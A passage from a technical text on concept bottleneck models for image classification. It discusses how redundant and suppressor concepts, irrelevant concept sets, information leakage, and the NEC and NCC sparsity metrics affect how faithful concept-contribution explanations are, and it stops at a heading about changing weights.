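Suppose a bird model has the concepts "red crest" and "red crown", and their scores are equal in every photograph. If both scores are $c$, the two concepts together add $(w_1 + w_2)\,c$ to the class score, so only the sum of their weights matters. Here are three pairs of weights that add up to 2, with the contributions for a photograph where both scores are 3:

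| Weights | Contributions | Total | L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | L2 penalty (half the sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 and −3 | 15 and −9 | 6 | 8 | 17 |

The predictions are identical in all three rows, but the crown is irrelevant in the first, as important as the crest in the second, and evidence against the class in the third.

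The L2 penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. The L1 penalty is larger for 5 and −3 than for the other two pairs, but it is the same for those two pairs and for any other two non-negative weights that sum to 2. An elastic net therefore selects equal weights, even with $\alpha = 0.99$, the value that label-free CBMs use. But if the raw crown scores were always 10% higher than the crest scores, the same penalty would put all the weight on the crown.

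Researchers who predict what people see or do from brain scans have the same problem. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that a voxel, a small cube of brain tissue in a scan, can get a weight of zero under a sparsity penalty because other voxels are sufficient for the prediction. Likewise, a zero weight for "red crest" may only mean that the head uses "red crown" instead.

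The combined contribution of the two concepts is 6 in every row, so a chart could safely show them as one bar. But the three heads agree only when the two concepts have equal scores. In a photograph with a crest score of 3 and a crown score of 1, the heads would add 6, 4 and 12 points.

### Redundancy in a linear concept layer

In many CBMs, some of the redundancy holds for every possible image. The concept layer in a label-free CBM or VLG-CBM is linear, so the concept scores are $W_c z$, where $z$ is the image network's internal description of the input. Suppose $z$ consists of $d$ numbers and the model has $K$ concepts. If $K$ is larger than $d$, the concept scores can't all vary independently, and there are at least $K - d$ independent lists of numbers $n$ for which $n^\top W_c = 0$. Adding such a list to a class's weights $w_r$ gives

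$$(w_r + n)^\top W_c\, z = w_r^\top W_c\, z + n^\top W_c\, z = w_r^\top W_c\, z ,$$

which is the old class score (apart from the bias term, which stays the same).

A small image network might have only two internal numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and three concepts. "Red head" has the score $z_1$, "red body" has the score $z_2$ and "red overall" has the score $z_1 + z_2$. An image with $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 1$ has concept scores of 3, 1 and 4.

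| Weights | Red head | Red body | Red overall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 0, −1, 2 | 0 | −1 | 8 | 7 |

These three heads give the same predictions for every photograph, but someone can tell them apart by editing a concept score by hand. Setting "red body" to 0 changes the total to 6, 7 or 8, depending on the head.

The label-free CBM for ImageNet computes 4,505 concept scores from the 2,048 numbers its image network produces for each picture. The CBM's weights for each class can therefore change in at least 2,457 independent ways without changing any prediction. Each class's weights can change separately, so the contrastive contributions between two classes can change too. A sparsity penalty usually selects one set of weights, but which set depends on the penalty and the scale of the concept scores.

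Contributions therefore add up exactly, but they are not unique. The conditions in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* determine a single set of contributions for any one head, but the three heads in the table are different functions of the concept scores that produce the same output for every image. A chart of contributions accurately describes the head the developers happened to train, and an equally accurate chart for another head could rank the concepts differently.

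### Concepts that cancel noise

Even when only one set of weights gives the best predictions, a concept can have a large weight without being related to the class. Suppose the score for "red plumage" is the bird's redness plus the light's redness, and the score for "evening light" is the light's redness alone. Cardinals have a redness of 1, other birds have a redness of 0, and the light is unrelated to the species. The best weights for "cardinal" are then 1 for "red plumage" and −1 for "evening light", because subtracting the second score from the first leaves only the bird's redness.

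| Photograph | Red plumage | Evening light | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal at noon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cardinal in the evening | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Other bird in the evening | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the second concept, the other bird would get a higher score than the cardinal at noon. Statisticians call a variable like "evening light" a suppressor. By itself it is useless for recognizing cardinals, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another variable. A user who sees a contribution of −2 for evening light might wrongly conclude that cardinals are rarely out in the evening.

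The example follows one that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), where one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

In their second example, the two classes have different averages in the first channel, which is informative, and the same average in the second, which is the suppressor. The suppressor's weight is positive and twice as large as the informative channel's. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone, and 0.92 for the best weighted sum of the two. Standardizing the channels would reduce the suppressor's weight to about 43% of the informative channel's, which is still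 far from zero.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that when a linear model has to filter out a distraction in its input, the distraction largely determines the direction of the model's weights. The weights alone therefore don't show which part of the input contains the useful signal.

### Attribution methods and suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common attribution methods do in such cases. Their model has two features with correlated noise, and only the first feature is related to the class. If $c$ is the correlation of the noise and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations, the best weights are in the ratio

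$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2} .$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. In one illustration, where the noise has a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

They proved that most of the methods they examined give the suppressor some importance, including plain weights, integrated gradients, LIME and both the interventional and observational versions of Shapley values. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, does the same. Tests that remove a feature and measure how much worse the predictions get also give the suppressor some importance, although researchers often use them to judge whether an explanation is correct.

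Whether this is a mistake depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues assume that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the class, which excludes suppressors. But the cardinal model uses the evening-light score and would make more errors without it. A contribution of −2 is correct for someone debugging the head, but misleading for someone who wants to learn about cardinals.

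It can also lead to bad advice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that explanations listing the changes needed for a different prediction will often include suppressors, even though changing a suppressor in the real world doesn't affect the outcome. For example, such an explanation might suggest photographing a bird at noon, which wouldn't change its species.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem with many methods in simulations, but says its extent in real applications is hard to estimate and recommends realistic simulations for each field. CBMs seem likely to have some suppressors, because anything that raises many concept scores at once, such as the magnitude of an image's internal representation, adds shared variation that the head can cancel.

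### Activation patterns and their limits

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to report an activation pattern instead of the weights. For one class of a CBM, the entry for concept $k$ is

$$a_k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c_k, s_r)}{\operatorname{Var}(s_r)} ,$$

which measures how strongly the concept score rises and falls with the class score over a set of images. In the cardinal example, the class score contains no trace of the light, so evening light gets 0 and red plumage gets 1. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, the suppressor also gets 0. Wilming and colleagues proved that this method gives suppressors no importance in their model, and attribute the success of this and a few similar methods to their use of correlations in the training data.

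But the activation pattern doesn't show which concepts the head uses. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) notes that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions, so all three pairs of weights for the crest and the crown give the same pattern, 0.5 for each concept. The pattern is therefore unique, but the crown gets 0.5 even when its weight is zero. Haufe and colleagues show that, for ordinary least squares, replacing the model's output with the true labels gives the same pattern up to a constant factor, so in that case the pattern describes the data and hardly depends on the model.

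A method called PatternAttribution takes the head into account again by multiplying each weight by its entry in the pattern. The product is zero for suppressors and for concepts with a weight of zero. But for the crest and the crown, the products are 1 and 0 with the first pair of weights, 0.5 and 0.5 with the second, and 2.5 and −1.5 with the third, so the explanation again depends on which of the equivalent heads the developers trained.

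Activation patterns also depend on the quality of the model they are computed from. The tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) advises caution when the model's predictions are poor, because its weights are then probably poor too.

A more serious problem for CBMs is that the pattern considers each concept separately, so a concept can get credit just for being correlated with another. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICON decomposition* on an ordinary network for diagnosing skin cancer. They trained it on photographs in which some melanomas had an artificial microscope lens around them, and it learned to rely on the lens. They then examined it on photographs where a timestamp often appeared with the lens. The training photographs had no timestamps, so the network could not have learned to rely on them, but a covariance-based method similar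 to activation patterns still gave the timestamp about 9% of the total importance.

Their own method gave the timestamp an importance of less than 1%. It measures how much of the variation inside the network each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, and assigns shared variation to the strongest contributor. This rule is sensible when a timestamp merely accompanies a lens. But if two concepts always have equal scores, no analysis of those scores can show which one to credit.

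### Random concepts

So far, the concept scores have meant what their names say. A CBM can also be accurate when they don't. Srivastava and colleagues proved that a concept layer with random weights can preserve everything a linear classifier needs. Take any linear classifier $f(z) = w^\top z + b$ on the image network's $d$ internal numbers, and replace the concept layer with $k$ random directions. The best linear head on these "concepts" then reproduces $f$ with an expected squared error of at most

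$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of $z$ in any direction.

A head with weights $\tilde{w}$ on the random concepts acts on $z$ with the weights $W_c^\top \tilde{w}$. With $d$ or more random directions, these can form any list of $d$ numbers, so the head can match $w$ exactly. With $k < d$ directions, it can match only the part of $w$ in their span. On average, a fraction $1 - k/d$ of the squared length of $w$ lies outside that span, and each unit of squared length outside it adds at most $\lambda_{\max}$ to the error. For an image network with 512 internal numbers, 128 random concepts lower the bound by a quarter, and 512 eliminate the error.

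Models with random concepts can still predict well when the head is sparse. With about five nonzero weights per class on the CUB bird dataset, a model with random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. The image network had already learned to classify these species, which probably helped. With a CLIP network on ImageNet, accuracy with random concepts was only 18.0%, compared with 52.9% for the label-free CBM.

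The theorem means that high accuracy is poor evidence that a trained CBM's concept scores match their names. It doesn't show that the concepts are meaningless, because a layer that scored every concept perfectly could also preserve all the information.

### Roman law as a concept set

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with concepts that have nothing to do with the pictures. They call the underlying weakness the linearity problem. If the concept layer and the head are both linear, then

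$$W_F\, W_c\, z = W z ,$$

where $W$ is a single table of weights, so the model computes nothing that a plain linear classifier on $z$ couldn't.

In one experiment, CBMs were trained on 100 ImageNet classes with three sets of concepts: relevant ones from GPT-3, words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law, and 2,500 random strings of letters. The purely linear CBMs were over 85% accurate even with the Roman law words or random strings. Their explanations for individual pictures included "jurisprudentes" and "psybxtfoxqxlw".

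Such a model's predictions still depend on the concept scores, and editing a score would change them, so Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that the model bypasses its concepts is slightly too strong. If the concept set is large enough, it doesn't restrict what the model can learn. The restriction from a small set may be one reason why Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model lost so much accuracy on CIFAR-100 with only 170 concepts.

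Their solution is to add a second linear layer to the concept stage, separated from the first by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The two stages then no longer reduce to one table of weights. Replacing the relevant concepts with irrelevant ones now lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points, but the model was still about 60% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing. A nonlinear concept stage therefore makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after.

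### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

The bird dataset allows a more direct check, because people have labelled the concepts in each photograph. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, from October 2026, trained several kinds of classifier to identify the species from these human labels alone. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy. A CBM trained on the usual version of the labels reached 72.6%, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, reached 76.9%.

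The usual labels explain part of the gap. Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, based on a majority vote, so a photograph may have a label for tail colour even if the tail is out of sight. These labels agree with the per-photograph ones in only about 82% of cases, yet the CBM predicted them with 94.8% accuracy. It could hardly have done so by looking for each concept separately, whereas a network that recognizes the species can get every label right without looking at the tail.

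To find out where the extra information came from, the audit limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. It then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores.

| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
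| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Smaller patches also make some real concepts harder to detect, so not all of the drop comes from removing information that didn't belong in the scores. But species accuracy fell most steeply with the first restriction, when concept accuracy fell by only about five points.

Small patches don't ensure that the model uses the right part of the image either. With the species-wide labels, the highest-scoring patch for a body concept was near the correct body part in only 18% of cases, compared with 80% for head concepts. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and therefore to every label the species has. With labels for each photograph, the figure for body concepts rose to 46%.

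The audit treats the 37.5% as a rough reference point, because a model whose scores reflect only the named concepts could exceed it. Only one person labelled each photograph, with some errors, and a yes-or-no label leaves out details that a good concept score could legitimately express, such as how curved a beak is. A model that is twice as accurate may be using real visual evidence for its concepts, but this would need to be checked.

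### Whether leakage is always bad

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a CBM's training requires each concept score to predict its concept, but usually doesn't require it to exclude other information. For example, a model could give cardinals a probability of 0.95 for red plumage and summer tanagers 0.85. Both scores correctly indicate red plumage, and the head can use the difference to tell the species apart.

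Their remedy is to penalize any variation in a score that its concept label can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. The cardinal and the tanager would then get nearly the same red-plumage score, and the head would need another concept to separate them.

Sometimes there is no such concept. The audit cites Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage can be necessary when the concept set is incomplete, as long as it stays in the right place. The audit supports this argument and gives CUB as an example of an incomplete set. A model that could use only what the human labels contain might misidentify most of the birds.

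This is a good argument for letting a model use extra information, but a weaker one for reporting that information under the name "red plumage". Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer, instead has separate unnamed features. Their contributions at least show how much of a class score the named concepts leave unexplained. Tapli and colleagues rightly object that such side channels make models less interpretable, but leakage into named scores does too, and it is harder to notice.

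### Faithful to the arithmetic, faithful to the names

An explanation of a CBM is faithful to the arithmetic if the contributions are the numbers that the head added up. Anyone with the weights and scores can check this by redoing the sum. The explanation is faithful to the named concepts if each score also depends on what its name describes. Checking this requires experiments on images, such as covering a bird's wing to see whether the score for its wing colour falls.

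A linear CBM whose concepts are named with random strings passes the first test perfectly. It would be true that "psybxtfoxqxlw" added a certain number of points to a class score, but nobody would learn anything about the picture from that. A real concept name can be just as uninformative, and readers are much more likely to think it explains something.

Concept embedding models can fail both tests. Their heads use the vectors as well as the scores, so a chart based on the scores alone doesn't account for the whole prediction. In the audit, blurring the relevant body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, but lowered the concept's score by only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did.

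The evening-light concept passes both tests, since its score measures the evening light and the head subtracts that score. A user would still be wrong to infer from its weight of −1 that cardinals avoid the evening.

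## How many concepts a prediction uses

Charts that explain a CBM's prediction usually list about five concepts. Whether five are enough depends on how many the prediction uses. Researchers count these by weight or by contribution. They also use both counts to limit information leakage, because a head that uses fewer concepts is less able to use extra information in the scores.

### Counting weights

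The Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), which Srivastava and colleagues introduced alongside VLG-CBM, is the average number of nonzero weights per class. With $R$ classes and $K$ concepts,

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{w_{r,k}\neq 0\} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Srivastava and colleagues compare CBMs at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts. They also report each model's average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

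Accuracy depends a lot on the NEC. On the CUB bird photographs, a label-free CBM is 53.5% accurate at an NEC of 5 but averages 69.1% over the six levels. Du and colleagues compare models at an NEC of about 30, so their accuracies aren't comparable with results at an NEC of 5.

A low NEC especially limits models with dense heads. LM4CV connects every class to every concept, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five concepts for all 200 bird species. With the same CLIP image network, LM4CV identified 3.6% of the birds and VLG-CBM identified 60.4%. VLG-CBM also had about five concepts per species, but different species could use different ones.

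NEC doesn't depend on the units of the concept scores or on the baseline, since changing either leaves zero weights at zero. But it counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 5. It is also an average across classes. When Srivastava and colleagues trained VLG-CBM to an NEC of 5, most classes had about five nonzero weights and a few had more.

### Counting contributions

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC limits how many concepts the whole model can use. An NEC of 5 allows five nonzero weights per class on average, so a model with three classes can use at most 15 concepts. This is a problem when the members of a class vary. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in fields, so it may need many concepts even though each photograph needs only a few.

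Their alternative is the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). For each image and each class, they sort the contributions by absolute value and count how many of the largest it takes to reach a set share $\tau$ of the total. NCC is the average of these counts. If $u^{(i)}_{r,(s)}$ is the $s$-th largest absolute contribution to class $r$ on image $i$, and there are $N$ images, then

$$\text{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\min\left\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u^{(i)}_{r,(s)} \ge \tau \sum_{s=1}^{K} u^{(i)}_{r,(s)}\right\} .$$

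De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95.

Here is an invented head for "pineapple" with six nonzero weights, applied to two photographs. The concept scores are standardized, so an absent concept has a score slightly below zero.

| Concept | Weight | Score, in a field | Contribution | Score, peeled | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky leaves | 0.60 | 6.0 | 3.60 | −0.1 | −0.06 |
| Rough brown skin | 0.50 | 6.0 | 3.00 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
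| Open field | 0.40 | 5.0 | 2.00 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| Yellow flesh | 0.30 | −0.1 | −0.03 | 10.0 | 3.00 |
| Cut rings | 0.25 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 10.0 | 2.50 |
| Plate | 0.20 | −0.2 | −0.04 | 8.0 | 1.60 |

Counting weights gives six concepts for this class. In the field photograph, the absolute contributions add up to 8.72. The two largest cover 76% of that and the three largest cover 99%, so it takes three concepts to reach 95%. It also takes three for the peeled pineapple, where the three largest contributions cover 97%, but they come from different concepts than in the field photograph.

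Reaching 100% coverage takes all six concepts for both photographs. De Santis and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so NCC at $\tau = 1$ equals NEC. The running total reaches 100% only once it includes every nonzero contribution, and each nonzero weight produces one unless the concept's score is exactly zero. Standardized logits are almost never exactly zero. When scores are exactly 0 or 1, absent concepts can contribute zero, and NCC can be below NEC even at full coverage.

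### M-CBM under each limit

De Santis and colleagues trained their model, M-CBM, to an NEC of 5 and separately to an NCC of 5 on CUB, ImageNet and ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts in use, NEC 5 | Concepts in use, NCC 5 | Accuracy, NEC 5 | Accuracy, NCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 7 | 29 | 47 | 69.38% | 72.75% |
| CUB | 200 | 253 | 271 | 72.54% | 73.70% |
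| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,343 | 2,572 | 71.23% | 72.18% |

The difference is largest on ISIC, as expected from their argument. ISIC has seven classes, so an NEC of 5 allows 35 nonzero weights, while M-CBM has 73 concepts to choose from. With 200 classes, the same NEC allows 1,000 weights for 278 concepts, so it hardly restricts which concepts the model can use.

Much of the gain in accuracy on ISIC probably came from the more common diagnoses, because accuracy rises only from 68.97% to 70.14% when all seven diagnoses count equally. Some gain was also likely because an NCC of 5 is the looser limit. For any head, the count at 95% coverage can't exceed the count at 100%, so it can't exceed NEC. A model with an NCC of 5 can therefore have many more than five weights per class, and extra weights usually improve accuracy. The comparison does show that M-CBM can use these extra weights while most of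 each class score still comes from about five concepts.

Other work supports the idea that a dataset with few classes can need many concepts. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build CBMs that add concepts in a fixed order and can predict after any number of them. On three datasets of everyday images with 10 to 20 classes, the models needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of their full accuracy. On the skin lesion dataset, which has seven classes, they needed 135. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and to the weak network that guided the choice of concepts. Their model differs from M-CBM in many ways, but a cap of 35 concepts seems low for such a task.

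### The top-five pruning test

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a chart of the five largest contributions can misrepresent a model unless its developers limited NEC during training. To test this on CUB, they kept only the five weights with the largest absolute values for each class and counted how many predictions changed.

| Model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
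| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

VLG-CBM's result was almost guaranteed, because its developers had trained it to use an average of five concepts per class. The few predictions that changed presumably involve classes with more than five weights. Random guesses among 200 species would disagree with the original model 99.5% of the time, so pruning preserved almost none of LM4CV's decisions. The label-free CBM may have kept a surprising number of its predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues tune these models to between 25 and 35 nonzero weights per class. If this model was tuned the same way, the test deleted at least 80% of its weights and still left half of its predictions unchanged.

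However, the test selects concepts by weight, while the charts it is meant to assess show the concepts with the largest contributions. In the pineapple example, pruning to the three largest weights would keep leaves, skin and field. The contributions for the field photograph would still add up to 8.6, but those for the peeled pineapple would fall from 6.91 to −0.19, and the model would probably predict something else. Yet a chart of the peeled pineapple's three largest contributions covers 97% of the absolute total.

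The test therefore shows that the five largest weights per class can't replace these heads. This is a good reason to distrust a short list of weights as a global explanation of a label-free CBM, LaBo or LM4CV. The test doesn't measure how much a chart of concept contributions for one image leaves out. A direct test would keep only the five largest contributions to each class on each image, which can come from different concepts in different images.

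The pruning may also do damage that has little to do with the number of concepts. With raw CLIP similarities, deleting a weight also removes what the concept adds to the class's score for an average image. That amount can differ between classes, and the old bias terms no longer offset it. This could explain some of the changes in LaBo and LM4CV.

In the same paper's example charts for three bird photographs, the label-free CBM's five largest contributions make up only 63%, 58% and 50% of the sum of all contributions. Three photographs are a small sample, but the charts are more direct evidence about contributions than the pruning test is, and they support Srivastava and colleagues' conclusion.

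*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that keeps only the highest-scoring concepts for each image. With five concepts, the smallest number tested, a label-free CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 39.7% to 25.0%. Because the test ignores the weights, it can keep a high-scoring concept that has no effect on the leading classes and drop one with a modest score and a large weight. Like the pruning test, it may remove concepts that a chart would show.

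### Sparse for each class, dense for each image

NEC and NCC both count concepts for one class at a time. A model can use few concepts for every class and still use thousands on a single image, because different classes use different ones. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, a later version of the paper with the electric ray, measured this. They counted a concept as active on an image if its score was nonzero and it had a nonzero weight for at least one class. The results for ImageNet include two versions of their own model, one of which selects concepts separately for each image:

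| Model | Concepts available | Active per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 4,521 | 4,238 | 78.1% |
| VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | 4,300 | 3,019 | 78.8% |
| Schrodi, no selection | 3,000 | 3,000 | 79.8% |
| Schrodi, with selection | 3,000 | 42 | 79.3% |

VLG-CBM has 3,019 active concepts, which is compatible with an NEC of 5. Five nonzero weights for each of 1,000 classes make 5,000 in total, enough for every active concept to have a nonzero weight for one or two classes. Concept scores are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept with a nonzero weight changes some class score on every image.

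To reduce the number of concepts a prediction uses, Schrodi and colleagues keep only the 42 concepts whose similarity scores exceed their learned offsets by the most, and set the other scores to zero before the head. The head is still linear in the remaining concepts. On ImageNet, this selection lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) selects concepts separately for each image because an L1 penalty on the weights switches a concept off for every image, or for every image of a class, and so may discard one that matters in only a few. With per-image selection, some concepts were active in only one or two examples of a class. *Clarity* likewise applies sparsity to the number of active concepts per image.

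A count over all classes overstates how many concepts a user has to read. For a given prediction, most of VLG-CBM's 3,019 concepts affect only classes that have almost no chance of being chosen. To explain why the model preferred one class to a particular rival, a user needs only the weights of those two classes, which involve about ten concepts at an NEC of 5.

Schrodi and colleagues' results show that the number of active concepts can be much larger than the number that account for most of a prediction. They counted how many concepts cover 95% of the absolute contributions to the predicted class. This is NCC restricted to that class, and they published it ten months before De Santis and colleagues introduced the name. On ImageNet, the model without selection had 3,000 active concepts per image but needed only 8.8 of them, on average, to reach 95%. Selection cut the number of active concepts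 by more than 98% but lowered the 95% count only to about 5.0. On Places365, a set of photographs of places, selection reduced the 95% count from 46.1 to 24.7, which is still far more than a five-line chart can show.

The count also varies between classes. Goldfish, jigsaw puzzles and piggy banks typically needed a single concept, while golden retrievers and monasteries needed around 13. Stammer and colleagues found similar differences between images, using a model that stops adding concepts once it is confident enough. It passed 90% confidence after two concepts for a photograph of a gorilla and after three for a boxer dog, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. Concepts the model hasn't added play no part in its prediction, unlike those left out of an ordinary chart, which are still in the sum.

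Counting a concept as active only if its score or gate exceeds a threshold can be badly misleading. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) trained a concept model to recognize AI-generated pictures, with a gate that sets how much of each concept gets through. As the sparsity penalty grew, the average number of active concepts per image fell from about 73 to 0.2. Detection quality was 0.84 at both ends and peaked at 0.88 with about 14 concepts. Under the strongest penalty, the gates let through very small values, and weights as large as 51 in the head compensated for them, so a lower count does not mean a proportionally simpler model. Rescaling likewise offsets smaller scores with larger weights.

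### What a count of contributions can miss

NCC avoids that problem because contributions don't depend on the units of the scores, but NCC does depend on the baseline. In the cardinal photograph, red plumage, the beak and webbed feet contribute 2.0, 0.4 and 1.0 when measured from the training means, and all three are needed to reach 95%. When measured from the scores of absent concepts, they contribute 2.5, 2.4 and 0.0, and two are enough. De Santis and colleagues standardize their scores, so their counts use the training mean as the baseline.

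The effect can be far larger in a model with raw scores. LaBo has many tiny contributions, so when they are measured from zero, it would need over 1,500 concepts to reach 95% on one of the bird photographs. If most of these contributions are the same in every photograph, measuring them from the training mean could greatly reduce that number.

NCC also ignores whether contributions cancel. Suppose three concepts contribute 10, −10 and 1. The absolute total is 21, and the first two concepts cover 95.2% of it, so the count is two. But those two cancel, and only the third raises the class score above the baseline, by 1 point. LM4CV's explanations show that large opposing contributions occur in practice. Overlapping concepts can also produce contributions that cancel. Of the equivalent heads for the red crest and the red crown, NCC counts one concept for the head with contributions of 6 and 0,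 and two for the head with 15 and −9.

Absolute values are useful because they limit the effect of the unlisted concepts. If the listed concepts cover 95% of the absolute total, the others can't move the class score by more than 5% of that total in either direction. Signed sums give no such guarantee, because a remainder of zero could consist of +50 and −50. However, 5% of the absolute total can be a large part of the class score. With contributions of 10, −10 and 1, it is 1.05, while the contributions sum to 1.

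An NCC of 5 means that five concepts account for at least 95% of the contributions to one class. De Santis and colleagues describe this as five concepts explaining at least 95% of the decision, which is too strong, because the contributions to one class don't alone determine which class the model predicts. The cardinal's score was only 0.3 points higher than the summer tanager's, and concepts outside the 95% could easily close a gap of that size.

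NCC averages over every class, not just the predicted one. On ImageNet, each image adds 1,000 counts, and 999 of them are for classes the model didn't predict. So even when NCC is 5, five concepts may not cover 95% of the contributions a user sees. De Santis and colleagues mention that developers can compute NCC for the predicted class alone, as Schrodi and colleagues had done, and this seems better for judging charts.

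Another option is to fix the number of concepts and report how much they cover. *SCoCCA* (2026), which breaks an image's internal description into concepts, does this with the ten largest. It also uses the Hoyer index, which needs no cutoff. For a list of $K$ values $v$, the index is

$$\frac{\sqrt{K} - \lVert v\rVert_1 / \lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt{K} - 1} ,$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. It is 0 when all the values are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. Applied to contributions, it would still depend on the baseline and ignore cancellation.

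Many charts end with the sum of all the concepts not listed, which gives a rough check on whether the listed concepts account for most of the prediction. M-CBM's chart for a photograph of a bridegroom lists five contributions that add up to 9.48, led by "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" at 4.07. The other 2,643 concepts add 0.26. However, a sum can be small because large positive and negative contributions cancel out. Separate totals for the positive and negative contributions would show whether this had happened.

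## What happens when concepts are removed, edited or shown to people

With a linear head, setting one concept's score to its baseline lowers the class score by exactly that concept's contribution, and setting several lowers it by the sum of their contributions. Contributions therefore predict the effect of correcting a single image's concept scores. Changing a weight, however, alters the class score of every image on which the concept's score isn't zero.

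### Correcting one image

A correction usually aims to change the predicted class. Suppose a model prefers class $a$ to class $b$, and a user changes the score of concept $k$ from $c_k$ to $c'_k$. Class $b$ overtakes class $a$ if

$$(w_{a,k} - w_{b,k})\,(c_k - c'_k) > s_a - s_b .$$

The left side is the contrastive contribution of concept $k$, with the new score as the baseline. The right side is class $a$'s lead before the edit.

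In the cardinal photograph, "cardinal" scores 4.4 and "summer tanager" scores 4.1. Red plumage contributes the most to the cardinal's score, but setting the plumage score to its training mean lowers both class scores by 2.0, so the prediction stays the same. The beak contributes only 0.4 to the cardinal's score, but setting the beak score to its mean ties the two classes at 4.0. A user who wants to know which correction would change the prediction therefore needs to see the contributions to both classes.

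Such corrections worked in two published examples. De Santis and colleagues describe a skin lesion that M-CBM misdiagnosed as basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set that score to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis. Oikarinen and colleagues' model mistook the strainer for a poke bonnet, and they corrected it by changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0. Both models standardize their scores, so zero means average. By the inequality above, "poke bonnet" must have led "strainer" by less than 2.70 times the difference between their weights for "a hat".

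A list of weights wouldn't have exposed either error. A hat is good evidence for a bonnet, so a large weight between them looks sensible. The mistake was in the hat's score. But a changed prediction doesn't prove that a score was wrong, because setting a correct score to zero can also change the prediction if its contribution is large enough. Someone still has to check the picture to confirm that it contains no hat.

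Oikarinen and colleagues sort their model's errors into four types, which helps to decide what to edit:

- The label is wrong or ambiguous, so there is nothing to fix in the model.
- The model lacks a concept it needs, such as a fine pattern that separates two species of snake.
- A concept score is wrong, as with the hat. Correcting the score fixes that image.
- The scores look right but the weights still lead to the wrong class. Correcting the weights may fix other images too.

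### Changing weights for every image

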